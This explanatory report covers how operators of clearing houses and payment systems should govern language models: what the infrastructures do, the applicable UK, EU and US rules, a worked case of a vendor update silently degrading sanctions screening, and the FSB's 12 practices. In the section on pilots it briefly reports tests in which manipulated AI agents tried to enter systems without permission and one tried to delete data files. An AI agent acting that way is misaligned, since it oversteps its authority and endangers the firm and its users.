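# Governing the use of language models in clearing houses and payment systems

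## What clearing houses and payment systems do, and why their failures spread

A financial market infrastructure is a shared system through which banks and other firms clear, settle or record payments, securities and derivatives. The company or central bank that runs it is the operator. Operators' compliance, risk and operations departments have begun to use language models, which are AI models that are trained on text and produce text, code or instructions in reply to a prompt. Most operators buy access to these models from a few vendors. How tightly an operator should control their use depends on what its infrastructure does and who is harmed when something goes wrong.

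The *Principles for financial market infrastructures* (PFMI; CPSS-IOSCO, 2012) set international standards for five types of infrastructure. CPSS, now called CPMI, is a committee of central banks, and IOSCO is a body of securities regulators. A payment system transfers money among its participants. A central securities depository keeps the accounts that show who holds which shares and bonds, and in many countries it also runs the securities settlement system that transfers them. A clearing house, or central counterparty, becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so it bears the loss if a member defaults. The fifth type, the trade repository, stores data on trades.

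According to the Bank of England (2026), the UK's securities depository settles over £1 trillion of transactions a day, and payment systems carry over £400 billion. UK clearing houses clear contracts with a notional value of trillions of pounds daily. Notional value is the sum on which the parties calculate what they owe each other, and it far exceeds what anyone stands to lose.

### A payment from start to finish

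Suppose a solicitor completes a house purchase and asks the buyer's bank to send £600,000 to the seller's bank. The payment goes through CHAPS, the UK's high-value payment system, which the Bank of England operates. The buyer's bank sends an instruction over Swift, the messaging network that banks share. The Bank of England moves the money from the account the buyer's bank holds there to the one the seller's bank holds there, and confirms the transfer. The seller's bank then credits its customer.

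Each CHAPS payment settles individually and in full on the day the bank submits it. The Bank of England's *CHAPS* page describes the transfer between the banks as irrevocable, so if the money has gone to the wrong place, the sender has to ask for it back. CHAPS opens at 6am, stops taking customer payments at 5.40pm and closes at 6pm. In the second quarter of 2026 it settled about 215,000 payments worth £412 billion a day, according to the Bank of England's *Average daily RTGS settlement volumes*. That is roughly £1.9 million a payment. Retail systems such as Faster Payments handle far more and far smaller payments, and settle only the net differences between banks at set times of day.

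A purchase of government bonds needs one more step, which is to change the record of who owns them. In the UK this happens in CREST, the settlement system of the depository Euroclear UK & International. The bond transfer and the payment either both go through or neither does, an arrangement called delivery versus payment, so the buyer never pays for a bond that fails to arrive.

### A cleared trade from start to finish

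*Central counterparties* (Rehlon and Nixon, 2013) gives the example of a construction company that has borrowed for three years at a floating interest rate and would rather pay a fixed one. It asks its bank for an interest rate swap, a contract to exchange one kind of interest payment for the other. The bank does not want to keep the interest rate risk, so it enters an offsetting swap with a dealer. If the bank and the dealer clear that swap, the clearing house replaces their contract with two, one between itself and the bank and one between itself and the dealer, so that neither depends on the other's survival.

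Both members must post collateral, called initial margin, at the outset. The clearing house sets each member's initial margin to cover the loss it would probably suffer while replacing the contract if that member defaulted. As interest rates move, the swap gains value for one member and loses value for the other. The losing member pays the difference to the clearing house, usually every day, and the clearing house passes it on to the other member. These payments are called variation margin. If neither member defaults, the payments continue until the swap expires after three years.

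Clearing also reduces what members owe. In another of Rehlon and Nixon's examples, Bank A owes Bank C £8 million, C owes Bank B £10 million, and B owes A £6 million. With a clearing house in the middle, A and C each pay in £2 million and B receives £4 million.

If the dealer does default, the clearing house tries to auction the dealer's side of the swap to another member. Suppose, with invented figures, that this leaves a loss of £5 million. The dealer's initial margin covers the first £3 million. The dealer's contribution to the default fund, a pool that every member pays into in advance, covers the next £1 million. The clearing house then puts in £400,000 of its own capital, and the other members' contributions to the fund absorb the last £600,000. If the fund had run out, the clearing house could in many cases have called on surviving members for more money, up to a limit.

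These defences look strong against the defaults they are meant to absorb. The Bank of England's *2025 CCP Stress Test* (2025) assumed that the two members whose failure would do most damage defaulted together, during a market shock that the Bank rated as a 1 in 3,500 event. The worst-hit service, futures and options at ICE Clear Europe, would have used 19% of its default fund.

But a loss that starts inside the clearing house is covered differently. The Bank of England's *Central counterparty resolution execution and resolvability outcomes* (2026) says that clearing houses' rules typically do not allocate every loss from operational failures, cyber-attacks or legal claims. Some investment losses pass to members under the rules, and the rest fall on the clearing house's own capital. If that capital ran out, the Bank could take over the clearing house and demand cash from its members, up to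 three times their required default fund contributions. A costly mistake by an operator using a language model would cause this kind of loss, so the default fund's strong result in the stress test is little evidence of how well the system would absorb it.

### Why members cannot switch quickly

A firm that distrusts its clearing house cannot simply stop clearing. Many standard derivatives must be cleared, and the UK government's *Expanded Resolution Regime for Central Counterparties* notes that firms subject to this obligation must by law have access to clearing, either as members or as clients of members. A firm could switch to another clearing house if one clears the same product, but moving existing positions is expensive. At LCH in London, a firm's swaps in different currencies can partly offset one another, which reduces its margin. If the firm moves only its euro swaps, it may lose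 some of this offset and may have to post more collateral in total. The EU securities regulator ESMA's *Assessment report under Article 25(2c) of EMIR* examined this cost for the case in which EU firms lost access to LCH's swap service. The same euro swap is also worth different amounts at LCH and at its German rival Eurex, as GlobalCapital's *Learning Curve* explains. The difference varies over time, so a firm cannot know long in advance what a transfer will cost.

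The EU has tested how much these costs constrain firms. Since 2025 it has required firms with significant business in certain derivatives to keep an active account at a clearing house inside the EU. By February 2026, around 500 firms had notified regulators that the rule covered them, according to ESMA's *Interim report of the effectiveness of the active account requirement* (2026). Yet in the second quarter of 2026 LCH had 87.6% of euro swaps and Eurex had 12.4%, according to Clarus' *Rates derivatives CCP shares show mixed Q2 dynamics* (2026). More than 80% of the euro swap accounts that investment firms had opened at Eurex were unused, the trade publication Risk.net reported in *Many Eurex accounts remain inactive as reporting deadline looms*.

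This is imperfect evidence, since the rule does not require firms to move all their business, and many clearly prefer to stay. A&O Shearman's *ESMA reports early impact of AAR on EU clearing activity* (2026) mentions that some have moved entirely. Still, these firms had long notice and a working alternative, while a member whose clearing house failed suddenly would have no notice. The European Commission seems to share the worry. It has extended EU firms' access to UK clearing houses until June 2028, citing short-term financial stability, according to EU Reporter's *Commission extends time-limited equivalence for UK central counterparties*.

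Payment systems are no easier to replace. A bank should expect joining CHAPS directly to take twelve to eighteen months. Fnality, a newer wholesale system for sterling, has operated only under limits since it started in December 2024.

### How an operator's error differs from a bank's

When a bank wrongly blocks a payment or misjudges a borrower, the damage falls mainly on the bank and the customer, who can often go elsewhere. An error by the operator of a clearing house or payment system reaches every participant at once, and there is limited time to fix it. The difference is one of degree, because some banks are also hard to replace, and several thousand institutions reach CHAPS only through one of its 35 or so direct participants.

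Ordinary faults can disrupt a payment system. On 31 July 2024 a digital certificate, a credential that computers use to verify one another, expired inside the Bank of England's systems. This disrupted CHAPS settlement from 4.39pm to 6.10pm, past its normal closing time, and the Bank had to keep the system open for about an extra hour. Two months later CHAPS ran slowly from 6am on a Monday because staff had switched on additional logging after the Friday close and a faulty procedure had left it running. They had to halt settlement for ten minutes to turn it off. Infrastructures also depend on one another. A 39-minute outage in January 2024 stopped CHAPS and CREST at the same time, and LCH is a direct participant in CHAPS.

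The July and September incidents both caused delays. The Bank of England records that every payment banks had submitted still settled after the July incident. That is reassuring about outages, which everyone notices within minutes, but less so about wrong decisions. If an operator releases a payment it should have stopped, the system processes it normally and the transfer becomes final.

Clearing houses can spread an error through margin. A clearing house calculates what each member must post, and members have little time to find the money. The Bank of England's *Draft supervisory statement on CCP margin* warns that a margin model which reacts too strongly to volatile markets can worsen a shortage of cash by requiring large amounts of extra collateral. When markets fell in April 2025 after US trade announcements, variation margin requirements at UK clearing houses rose by 149%, and members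 met them, according to a letter from the Bank of England to the Chancellor. Those calls reflected real price changes, but a mistaken parameter could cause a similar rush for cash without any such change.

If clearing stopped altogether, exchanges might suspend new trades, and dealers in cleared swaps would struggle to trade too. For example, the Hong Kong Futures Guarantee Corporation failed after the 1987 stock market crash, and the city's stock and futures exchanges closed for four days.

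### What language models and agents add

A language model generates text one fragment at a time by estimating which fragment is likely to come next. On its own, it produces only text, and a person or another program decides what to do with it. An agent is a language model that can also take actions through software tools. If the operator has given it permission, it might query a database, change a setting or release a payment. An agent's mistake may therefore take effect before anyone has a chance to reject it.

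Language models differ from the software that operators are used to controlling. Their output can vary for the same input, partly because the software usually selects each piece of text with some randomness. An operator that submits the same alert twice may get two different recommendations, so one successful test proves little. Their errors can also be harder to notice. Conventional software often fails with an error code or a blank field, whereas a language model's wrong answer tends to read as smoothly as a right one, and a reviewer late in a shift may approve it.

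The vendor that develops the model usually also runs it, on its own machines or a cloud provider's. The vendor can update or withdraw the model, so the version an operator tested in March may not be the one it is using in June. The model's reasoning is also hard to verify. An engineer can trace a fixed rule line by line, but a language model's answer comes from calculations over billions of numbers. The model can write an explanation, but that is also generated text and may not describe what produced the answer.

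Human analysts are also inconsistent, and their accounts of their own decisions are not always accurate. But different analysts have different blind spots, while a single model can repeat the same mistake across a whole day's work.

Cruz Lopez, in *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in financial market infrastructures*, finds AI of various kinds in uses that run from fraud detection to margin setting. Language models have a place in three areas of an operator's work:

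- In compliance, they can help with screening. Imagine a payment system operator whose filters compare names in payments with sanctions lists and raise 5,000 alerts a day, most of them false. A model could read each alert and draft a recommendation to close it or pass it to an investigator.
- In risk management, a clearing house could have a model summarise members' accounts and news about them, to help its analysts spot one that is running short of cash.
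- In operations, a model could search system logs for the cause of a slowdown like the one in September 2024. An agent could go on to switch off the logging itself.

Operators already have rules for outsourcing, risk management and operational failure, but it is unclear whether those rules are enough for tools with these properties. A fault at a shared supplier can already stop a payment system. In July 2024, a worldwide fault in a Swift service halted CHAPS for just over four hours. A model vendor could serve an operator, its members and its software suppliers, often without any of them knowing that the others use the same vendor. It is also unclear whether supervisors, the public authorities that examine operators, can adequately examine processes whose outputs vary, whose models change and whose reasoning even the operator cannot fully check.

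## What the existing rules already require

The UK, the EU and the US have no binding rules on how a clearing house or payment system may use a language model in its core work. Their general rules on governance, risk and operational failure apply whatever technology an operator chooses. Most of these rules derive from the PFMI, which are not law in themselves. Each country gives them force through its own rules, which differ. CPMI-IOSCO, the two committees behind the PFMI, surveyed authorities for *FMIs’ reliance on third-party service providers* (2026) and found that some impose specific requirements on contracts, access and testing, while others state only general principles.

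### The three principles that matter most

Principle 2 concerns governance. The board must make clear who is responsible for what, decide how much risk the operator will accept, and give the risk management function enough authority to challenge the business. Board members also need the skills to do this. If a payment system operator's board approves a language model for screening and none of its members can question the test results, the operator has a governance problem before it starts using the model.

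Principle 3 requires a single framework for managing legal, credit, liquidity, operational and other risks. It also requires the operator to review the risks it takes on from other organisations and those it passes on to them. An operator can easily miss a language model's risks when they span departments. Suppose a clearing house's risk team uses a model to summarise members' accounts. The IT department may rate it as a minor text tool, because clearing carries on if it fails. But if a summary leaves out a member's shortage of cash, the clearing house may ask that member for too little collateral. The operator therefore has to manage such an error as both an operational risk and a credit risk.

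Principle 17 of the PFMI covers operational risk, which the PFMI define as the risk that faulty systems or processes, human error, poor management or outside events will reduce, worsen or interrupt an operator's services. The operator must identify and control plausible sources of such failures, including its suppliers. CPMI-IOSCO point out that, under the notes to Principle 17, an operator's contracts should give it the information it needs from its suppliers. They also found that authorities typically hold the operator ultimately responsible for the risks of work it outsources.

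The same principle sets the two time limits that dominate operators' continuity planning. An operator should plan to resume critical IT systems within two hours of a disruption and, even in extreme circumstances, to complete settlement by the end of the day. If a payment system that closes at 6pm fails at 2pm, it should be running again by 4pm, leaving two hours to work through the queue. Whether the operator meets these limits can depend on a supplier, as it did in July 2024, when a Swift fault halted CHAPS for over four hours.

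Whether the two-hour aim applies to a language model depends on what the model does. If staff use it to draft reports, losing it is an inconvenience. The model has become part of a critical system if payments wait until screening alerts are resolved and the operator no longer has enough analysts to read the alerts without it.

### Who must follow which national rules

| Rules | Operators covered | Recovery aim |
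|---|---|---|
| UK: operational resilience policy and Fundamental Rules | UK clearing houses and depositories, recognised UK payment system operators and certain of their service providers | Each operator sets an impact tolerance for each important service |
| EU: Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Clearing houses, depositories and trade repositories, along with most other financial firms | Two hours for the critical functions of clearing houses and depositories |
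| EU: European Central Bank (ECB) regulation on systemically important payment systems | Payment systems that the ECB has identified as systemically important, such as T2 and EURO1 | Two hours for critical systems, and settlement by the end of the day |
| US: Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) Rules 39.18 and 39.34 | Derivatives clearing houses registered with the CFTC | Next business day, or two hours for systemically important clearing houses and those that opt into the stricter rules |
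| US: Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Regulation SCI and clearing agency standards | Securities clearing houses and depositories registered with the SEC | Two hours for critical systems after a wide-scale disruption |
| US: Federal Reserve Regulation HH | Designated systems that neither the CFTC nor the SEC supervises, such as CHIPS and CLS | Two hours for critical systems, and settlement by the end of the day |

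**United Kingdom.** The operational resilience policy starts from services rather than systems. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector* explains that boards must identify the services whose disruption would harm the public interest, then set an impact tolerance (the longest or largest disruption the operator may allow) for each one. The operator then tests whether it could stay within that limit in extreme but plausible scenarios.

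Operators had until the end of March 2025 to comply. The Bank of England has since found their progress uneven. Its latest review concentrated on severe cyber-attacks and supplier outages. The Bank now expects operators to provide a minimum level of service for their most critical activities, even during recovery. If a supplier fails, this could mean switching to another supplier or falling back on manual work that staff can sustain.

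The ten Fundamental Rules have applied since 18 July 2026. The Bank of England (2025) requires operators, among other things, to act with "due skill, care and diligence", to have effective risk management systems, to maintain enough operational resilience, and to manage the risks their operations could pose to the financial system. The rules apply wherever an operator carries on its activities, so an operator that runs a model from an office abroad must still follow them.

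The Bank of England's *Fundamental Rules for Financial Market Infrastructures* sets out ten formal rules for clearing houses and depositories. Recognised payment system operators follow the same ten through a code of practice. The rules do not cover overseas operators for now. The Bank runs CHAPS itself, and its supervisors oversee the system without statutory powers but against the same standards.

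The Bank has shown that it will penalise operators and their suppliers. The Bank of England reports that it fined Vocalink, which runs the technology behind Faster Payments, £11.9 million for failing to comply fully with a direction. Because that penalty was for disobeying a specific order, it is weak evidence of how readily the Bank would punish a breach of a one-sentence rule.

**European Union.** DORA, which has applied since January 2025, makes an operator's management body responsible for technology risk and sets detailed duties on change control, detection, testing, incident reporting and suppliers. It covers clearing houses and depositories but not the operators of payment systems. The most important payment systems fall under an ECB regulation, first issued in 2014 and recast in 2025, that follows the PFMI closely, including both time limits. A company that ran a clearing house and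 a large payment system in the EU, and used the same language model in both, would therefore have to govern it under two sets of rules.

**United States.** Coverage depends on what an operator clears and who supervises it. Rule 39.18 requires every derivatives clearing house registered with the CFTC to run a risk analysis programme that covers areas including information security, systems development and quality assurance. Rule 39.34 sets the stricter two-hour limit and requires backup staff and equipment outside the area of the main site, with separate power, telecommunications and other critical infrastructure. CustomsMobile's *System safeguards for systemically important derivatives clearing organizations* reproduces the version of Rule 39.34 in force in early 2026.

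The SEC regulates securities clearing houses and the US depository. Its clearing agency standards turn the PFMI into rules, and Regulation SCI adds duties for the technology that directly supports functions such as clearing and settlement. In 2023 the SEC proposed to widen Regulation SCI, including its requirements on outside suppliers, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, strengthened Regulation HH's requirements on incident notification, testing and suppliers in 2024.

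### What regulators have written about AI itself

The most direct statement to clearing houses about AI is a December 2024 advisory from staff in four CFTC divisions, which reminds regulated firms of their existing duties (CFTC, 2024). The staff expected that clearing houses would use AI to detect cyber intrusions, update computer code, review whether members follow the rules, answer members' questions, and check data before settlement. The advisory lists the legal principles that still apply to each use.

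Two CFTC requirements matter most for an operator that buys its models. Under Rule 39.18, a clearing house retains responsibility when it outsources. It must also give CFTC staff prompt advance notice of all material planned changes to automated systems that may affect their reliability, security or capacity. So a clearing house that plans to use a language model in its settlement checks may have to tell the CFTC first.

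The advisory creates no new obligations and represents the views of staff, not necessarily those of the Commission. It still appears to stand. The CFTC has since withdrawn other staff advisories, including one on clearing digital assets (March 2025) and one on event contracts (February 2026), as Orrick's *CFTC withdraws proposed rule and staff advisory on event contracts* (2026) reports. No notice withdrawing the AI advisory seems to have appeared. The CFTC (2025) said it withdrew the digital assets advisory to avoid any suggestion that staff would treat digital asset derivatives differently from other products. That reason would not obviously apply to the AI advisory, which tells firms that the same rules apply with or without AI.

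If the staff withdrew it, Rule 39.18 would still bind clearing houses, but they would lose a useful list of where the rules might apply to AI. The staff warn against treating that list as a compliance checklist.

The EU AI Act is binding, but it mostly does not cover the uses that concern operators. Its strictest duties for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, and an annex lists the relevant uses. The annex's entry for critical infrastructure covers only safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Clearing houses fall outside this entry because the Act takes its meaning of digital infrastructure from a separate EU directive, which lists services such as cloud computing and data centres under that heading and clearing houses under another.

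The entry on credit scoring does not cover a clearing house's members either, because it applies to individuals and the members are companies. The Act also exempts systems that detect financial fraud from that entry. Systems that screen for sanctions, monitor members or search system logs would therefore not normally be high-risk.

Under the EU's AI Act, using a model to evaluate the performance of an operator's screening analysts could count as a high-risk employment use, even though using one to help decide which payments to stop would not be high-risk. The Act originally applied the duties for high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments have both backed 2 December 2027 as the new date.

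Since August 2025, the Act has also required vendors of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build systems on them. Since August 2026, it has generally required that people dealing directly with a chatbot be told it is a machine, which could affect an operator that uses one to answer members' staff.

### A model that gets worse without stopping

The payment system operator in the earlier example receives 5,000 screening alerts a day. A language model recommends closing or investigating each one, and a member of staff approves the recommendation. When the operator tested the model in March, it wrongly recommended closing 1% of the alerts that deserved an investigation. If ten alerts a day deserve one, that rate would mean about two wrong recommendations in a month of 20 working days.

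In June the vendor updates the model. It now wrongly recommends closing 20% of these alerts, which is two a day or 40 a month. Staff usually accept its recommendations, so most of those payments go through and become final.

Nobody notices the extra mistakes. The model is as fast as before and its explanations read just as well. The extra mistakes amount to fewer than one in every 2,500 alerts, so the overall accuracy the operator reports to its board barely changes.

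**Before the update,** the operator had a duty to control changes to its systems. DORA requires the firms it covers to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes, but an operator can do none of this if it does not know that a change is coming. The CFTC's requirement that clearing houses give advance notice has a similar weakness, because it concerns *planned* changes, and a clearing house does not plan an update that its vendor makes without warning.

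A vendor's unannounced change to a model would probably not excuse the operator. The operator remains responsible for outsourced work, and vendors are widely known to update their models. The Bank of England's guidance on the tenth Fundamental Rule, which concerns risks to the financial system, takes account of the information an operator could reasonably be expected to act on. An operator that let a vendor change a model in a critical process without notice would struggle to argue that a change for the worse was unforeseeable. Later sections cover how an operator should test updates and what notice its contract should require.

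The operator's general duties still apply while the model is giving worse answers. Principle 17 requires the operator to monitor the risks from its suppliers, and the Fundamental Rules require it to manage risk effectively. Sanctions law also applies, and the operator may be in breach of it.

The rules on recovery help much less. Operations have not stopped, so the operator has nothing to resume within two hours. The data are intact, so restoring them from a backup would not help. Nor would switching to the secondary site if it uses the same model from the same vendor. Rule 39.34 requires a systemically important clearing house's backup site to avoid relying on the same critical infrastructure as the main site, and a supervisor might argue that this includes a model vendor. But the rule names transportation, telecommunications, power and water, and an operator could easily read it as covering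 only physical infrastructure.

Checking against the end-of-day aim would not reveal the fault either, because every payment the operator released settled on time, including those it should have stopped. June's results were good on the measures that matter after an outage.

An impact tolerance could reveal the problem, depending on which limits the operator has set. UK policy requires a time limit but allows others, so the operator could also cap the number of genuine matches missed. If the only limit is on hours without service, the worse model will not breach it by missing more matches.

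**Once someone discovers the fault,** the operator probably has to report it, although the rules vary in how clearly they cover it:

- The seventh Fundamental Rule requires a UK clearing house or depository to disclose anything of which the Bank of England would reasonably expect notice, and the code of practice puts the same duty on payment system operators. A month of wrongly released payments would surely qualify. More detailed rules on reporting incidents and suppliers take effect in March 2027.
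- DORA defines an incident widely enough to include harm to the services a firm provides. But a firm must report only major incidents, and one of the tests for these is whether data have become inaccurate through unauthorised changes. A wrong recommendation from an authorised model is a poor fit.
- Regulation SCI covers events that significantly degrade a system, and also systems that operate in breach of the law or the operator's own rules. The second category suits a system that is running but wrong. It may not reach a screening tool, however, if that tool does not directly support clearing or settlement.
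- Regulation HH requires notice of a material degradation of critical operations, so it too goes beyond outages.

The existing rules cover bad output, but mostly in general terms, and they depend on the operator finding out about it. They don't specify how often an operator should check a language model's answers or how large a decline in quality it may tolerate. The limits on outages are much more precise. A board with a fixed budget may well spend it on the two-hour recovery aim, because everyone will notice a failure there.

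The rules can also discourage the right response, which is to switch a faulty model off. Suppose the operator discovers the fault at noon and does so. Staff must read the remaining alerts themselves, payments queue up, and settlement may run past the end of the day. Leaving the model on would keep the system on schedule. CPMI-IOSCO's 2016 guidance on cyber resilience partly addresses this by telling operators to use judgement and not resume a service if doing so would increase the danger. The same reasoning should allow an operator to pause a faulty model, but the guidance concerns cyber-attacks, so it would be safer to settle the point with the supervisor in advance.

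### Are technology-neutral rules enough?

The Bank of England's annual report describes its approach as technology-agnostic, meaning that it avoids requiring or prohibiting particular technologies. In its policy statement on the Fundamental Rules, the Bank argues that high-level outcomes can stay constant while it changes the detailed rules beneath them to allow innovation.

There is a good practical case for relying on general rules. The Fundamental Rules took effect in July 2026 and immediately covered every model an operator was using, including any that did not exist when the Bank began its consultation in November 2024. Rules about AI go out of date faster. The CFTC staff based their definition of AI on an executive order that President Trump revoked less than seven weeks after they published the advisory. The EU had to postpone its high-risk duties before they took effect.

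A stronger argument is that AI is not the only cause of the problem. If an operator loads an outdated sanctions list into conventional software, the software will also run on time and release payments it should have stopped. Participants suffer the same harm whether the error comes from AI or from the old list. A rule limited to AI would not cover the old list, and it would give operators a reason to argue that their tools were not AI.

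Critics of neutral rules can reply that a duty to be careful leaves an operator unsure when it has been careful enough. During the Bank of England's consultation, one respondent asked for more prescriptive guidance on three of the rules, including the one on risk management, and others asked how to document their compliance. The Bank declined to add the guidance, saying it would defeat the purpose of high-level rules, and told operators to use their judgement.

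That works when everyone knows what good practice is. Operators and auditors have decades of experience with backup sites, so "sufficient operational resilience" has a fairly clear meaning there. The CFTC advisory similarly tells clearing houses to follow generally accepted standards and industry best practices for AI systems, but there is little settled practice on how much to retest a language model each time its vendor changes it. After the June update, one operator might rerun 5,000 past alerts and another 50, and both could say they had followed the rules. A supervisor might not be able to show that the second had tested too little until payments had gone wrong.

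The CFTC may be moving towards the critics' view. Its chairman, Michael Selig, indicated in May 2026 that the agency may write rules on AI governance as firms begin to use AI for trading and financial advice, according to Risk.net's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*. In October he promised a "grounded" approach to AI agents in finance and asked the industry for its views, as Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports. Neither statement is a proposal, and it is unclear whether any new rules would cover clearing houses.

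The example of the worse model suggests that both sides are partly right. Some general duty applied at every stage, which supports the Bank. But the specific triggers, such as a planned change or an interruption, suit software that changes only when its owner changes it and that stops when it fails. Regulators could fix much of this without mentioning AI, by requiring operators to set a tolerance for wrong output as well as for lost service, and to treat a supplier's change to a critical system as their own. These rules would also cover the out-of-date sanctions list.

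They would still not tell an operator how to test a model whose answers vary between runs. That probably requires AI-specific guidance, which regulators can revise more easily than rules. The UK has an early chance to address both points, because the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority, its arm that supervises banks and insurers, planned to consult at the end of 2026 on managing technology and cyber risks.

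## Assigning responsibility and ranking each use by the harm it could cause

Before deciding how much to test or restrict a language model, an operator needs to know where it uses the model, who is responsible for each use, and how much harm a wrong answer could do. It needs this information because a general duty of care does not specify which of its models deserve the most attention.

### What operators use AI for so far

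The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard setters. In June 2026 it published a consultation draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. According to the draft's short account of financial market infrastructures, operators were exploring AI for detecting unusual transactions and inconsistent data, and for settlement, reconciliation and compliance. Some were "exploring or implementing" tools to improve stress tests or give early warning of defaults.

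That wording covers anything from an idea to a system in daily use, and the account does not separate language models from older kinds of AI. The difference also matters when reading operators' announcements. For example, Swift announced in October 2024 that it would add AI to its fraud controls to spot unusual payments. Such a tool learns from patterns in past transactions and does not need a language model.

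The evidence comes largely from surveys and authorities' conversations with the industry, so it depends on what institutions chose to report. Based on this evidence, the FSB counts large international banks, sophisticated trading firms and asset managers, and payment providers among the more advanced users, but not clearing houses or depositories. Even banks remain cautious about using AI for core decisions in customer-facing parts of the business.

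An operator can sort its uses into pilots and production by asking whether the model's output affects any payment, position or member. If it does, the use is in production, whatever the project team calls it. For example, a trial on copies of old alerts is a pilot, but it becomes production once analysts use the model to help close today's alerts.

Pilots can also do damage if they have access to live systems. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) cites the FSB's final report, which describes tests at a large life insurer where people manipulated AI agents into trying to enter systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files.

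### The FSB's 12 practices

The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026. It recommends 12 practices, which DIGIT summarises along these lines:

1. Align the use of AI with the institution's strategy and risk appetite, under senior oversight.
2. Set clear responsibilities for AI and its risks.
3. Bring AI risks into the existing risk framework, and keep records of where the institution uses AI.
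4. Keep governance, skills and controls up to date as the technology changes.
5. Assess the importance and risks of each use before deployment and throughout its life.
6. Choose models that suit the business need and the risks.
7. Keep the data for training, testing and use accurate, complete and secure.
8. Understand how systems reach their results, and add controls where this is hard.
9. Test and monitor performance regularly.
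10. Match human oversight to the risk, complexity and autonomy of each use.
11. Manage the cyber threats specific to AI.
12. Manage dependence on outside providers, including concentration and business continuity.

All 12 topics were already in the June draft, in the same order. The revisions after consultation added material on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

The FSB's guidance on agents changed the most clearly between the draft and the final version. Reuters reported in June that the draft had already proposed human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set size, and had suggested that firms could adapt their HR controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". In the final version, the FSB dropped the "synthetic employees" idea and told firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to Reuters'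 *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also said firms should recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

The FSB was right to drop the comparison between an agent and a new clerk. An employer can assume that a new clerk told to clear a queue of alerts will not delete it, and can discipline one who does. An employer cannot make that assumption about an agent or discipline it, so a person has to answer for everything the agent does.

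The practices are voluntary, and the FSB describes them as a flexible framework, but they may still influence how supervisors judge an operator. The law firm Skadden expects them to affect supervisory practice because they bring together what major regulators already expect (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). An operator that ignored them would struggle to show that it had met a duty such as "due skill, care and diligence".

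Smaller institutions may apply the practices more lightly, but most operators should not count on this. The FSB suggests in its draft that stronger practices may suit institutions that are highly connected or that use AI in critical functions. Even a clearing house with only 300 staff meets both descriptions.

The FSB's draft guidance covers every kind of financial institution, which leaves a gap for infrastructures. It defines the *materiality* of a use as its importance to the institution's own viability, critical operations and legal obligations, and *risk* as what could harm the institution or its customers. An operator's mistake can also harm others, such as a house seller whose bank is waiting for a payment, or a second infrastructure that settles through the first.

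Cruz Lopez's framework, by contrast, is specifically for financial market infrastructures. Its four headings are explainability, data, governance and ethics, and the first three correspond closely to practices on the FSB's list. An operator that buys its models will also need the FSB's separate headings for cyber threats, outside suppliers and human oversight.

Ethics has no heading of its own among the 12 practices, although the FSB's draft discusses conduct and effects on customers. An operator whose members are all companies can easily overlook the subject, even though those members compete with one another. If a clearing house uses a language model to summarise news about its members, and the model handles English better than Korean, the model may miss bad news about a Korean member that it would have caught about a British one. The clearing house would then unintentionally watch some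 members more closely than others.

The two frameworks work best together, with the FSB's list as the main structure and Cruz Lopez's headings as a check on it. An operator cannot determine from either one which of two uses is more dangerous.

### Who answers for a use

The board decides which uses of AI the operator will not allow. The FSB suggests in its draft that a board could prohibit fully automated decisions in critical areas, for example. The FSB also expects boards to revisit past decisions, including decisions *not* to use AI. A payment system operator that rejected a fraud model two years ago may now be missing frauds that a newer model would catch.

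A named executive should answer to the board for each important use. The FSB asks only for clear roles, and a committee might meet that requirement. But a committee that meets once a month cannot act in time if a vendor announces on a Thursday that it will replace the screening model on Monday. Somebody must have the authority to refuse the new version or switch to manual work.

The business owner sits below the executive and manages the department that relies on the output. For the screening model, this would be the head of financial crime operations, because that person knows what a missed match looks like. The head of IT may have installed the model but is poorly placed to notice if its recommendations get worse.

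An independent risk function then challenges the owner's assessment and monitors the operator's uses as a whole. Internal audit checks whether everyone did what they said they would. An auditor might pick ten uses from the operator's records and sit with the staff concerned to see whether they use the model as the records describe.

This division follows banks' three lines of defence: the business, the risk function and audit. The FSB adds that people who test, evaluate or audit AI should be separate from its developers and skilled enough to challenge them.

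One of the FSB's case studies shows how hard this separation can be. A large international bank found that scattered AI projects were holding it back, so it created a central AI group reporting to the chief executive. The group chooses which uses to pursue, coordinates their deployment, and ensures that they follow the bank's risk, security and compliance standards. The same people are therefore responsible both for speeding up adoption and for its safeguards. The FSB presents the arrangement as a success, and a central group probably does apply standards more consistently, but an operator that copies it should let its risk function make the final decision on how risky each use is.

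At a small operator, the only people who understand the model may be the ones who built the system around it, so the operator may need to pay for an outside reviewer. The model vendor's test results are useful evidence, but the vendor wants to make a sale and has not tested the model on the operator's alerts.

### Building the inventory

An inventory lists every use of AI in the organisation in enough detail to manage each one. The FSB reports that large banks often keep theirs in dedicated software that tracks approvals and shows which models depend on others, while some banks with fewer uses rely on a spreadsheet. A spreadsheet is probably adequate for an operator with 30 uses if someone is responsible for keeping it current.

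Each entry should describe a *use* rather than a model. A clearing house might have one model that both drafts emails and summarises members' accounts, and these need very different controls. For the screening model in the running example, the entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Recommends closing or investigating each screening alert |
| Prohibited use | Releasing a payment without a person's approval |
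| Model | Vendor, model name and exact version |
| Route | Reached through the screening software, whose supplier buys the model from the vendor |
| Data | Payment messages, sanctions lists and past decisions on alerts |
| Responsible people | Head of financial crime operations; chief operating officer |
| Known limits | Less reliable with names translated from other alphabets |
| Latest results | Date of the last test and any problems still open |
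| Without it | Number of trained analysts, and how many alerts they can read in a day |
| Rank | Current rank, the reasons for it and the date of the next review |

Most of these fields come from the list in the FSB's draft, but the "without it" field is an addition.

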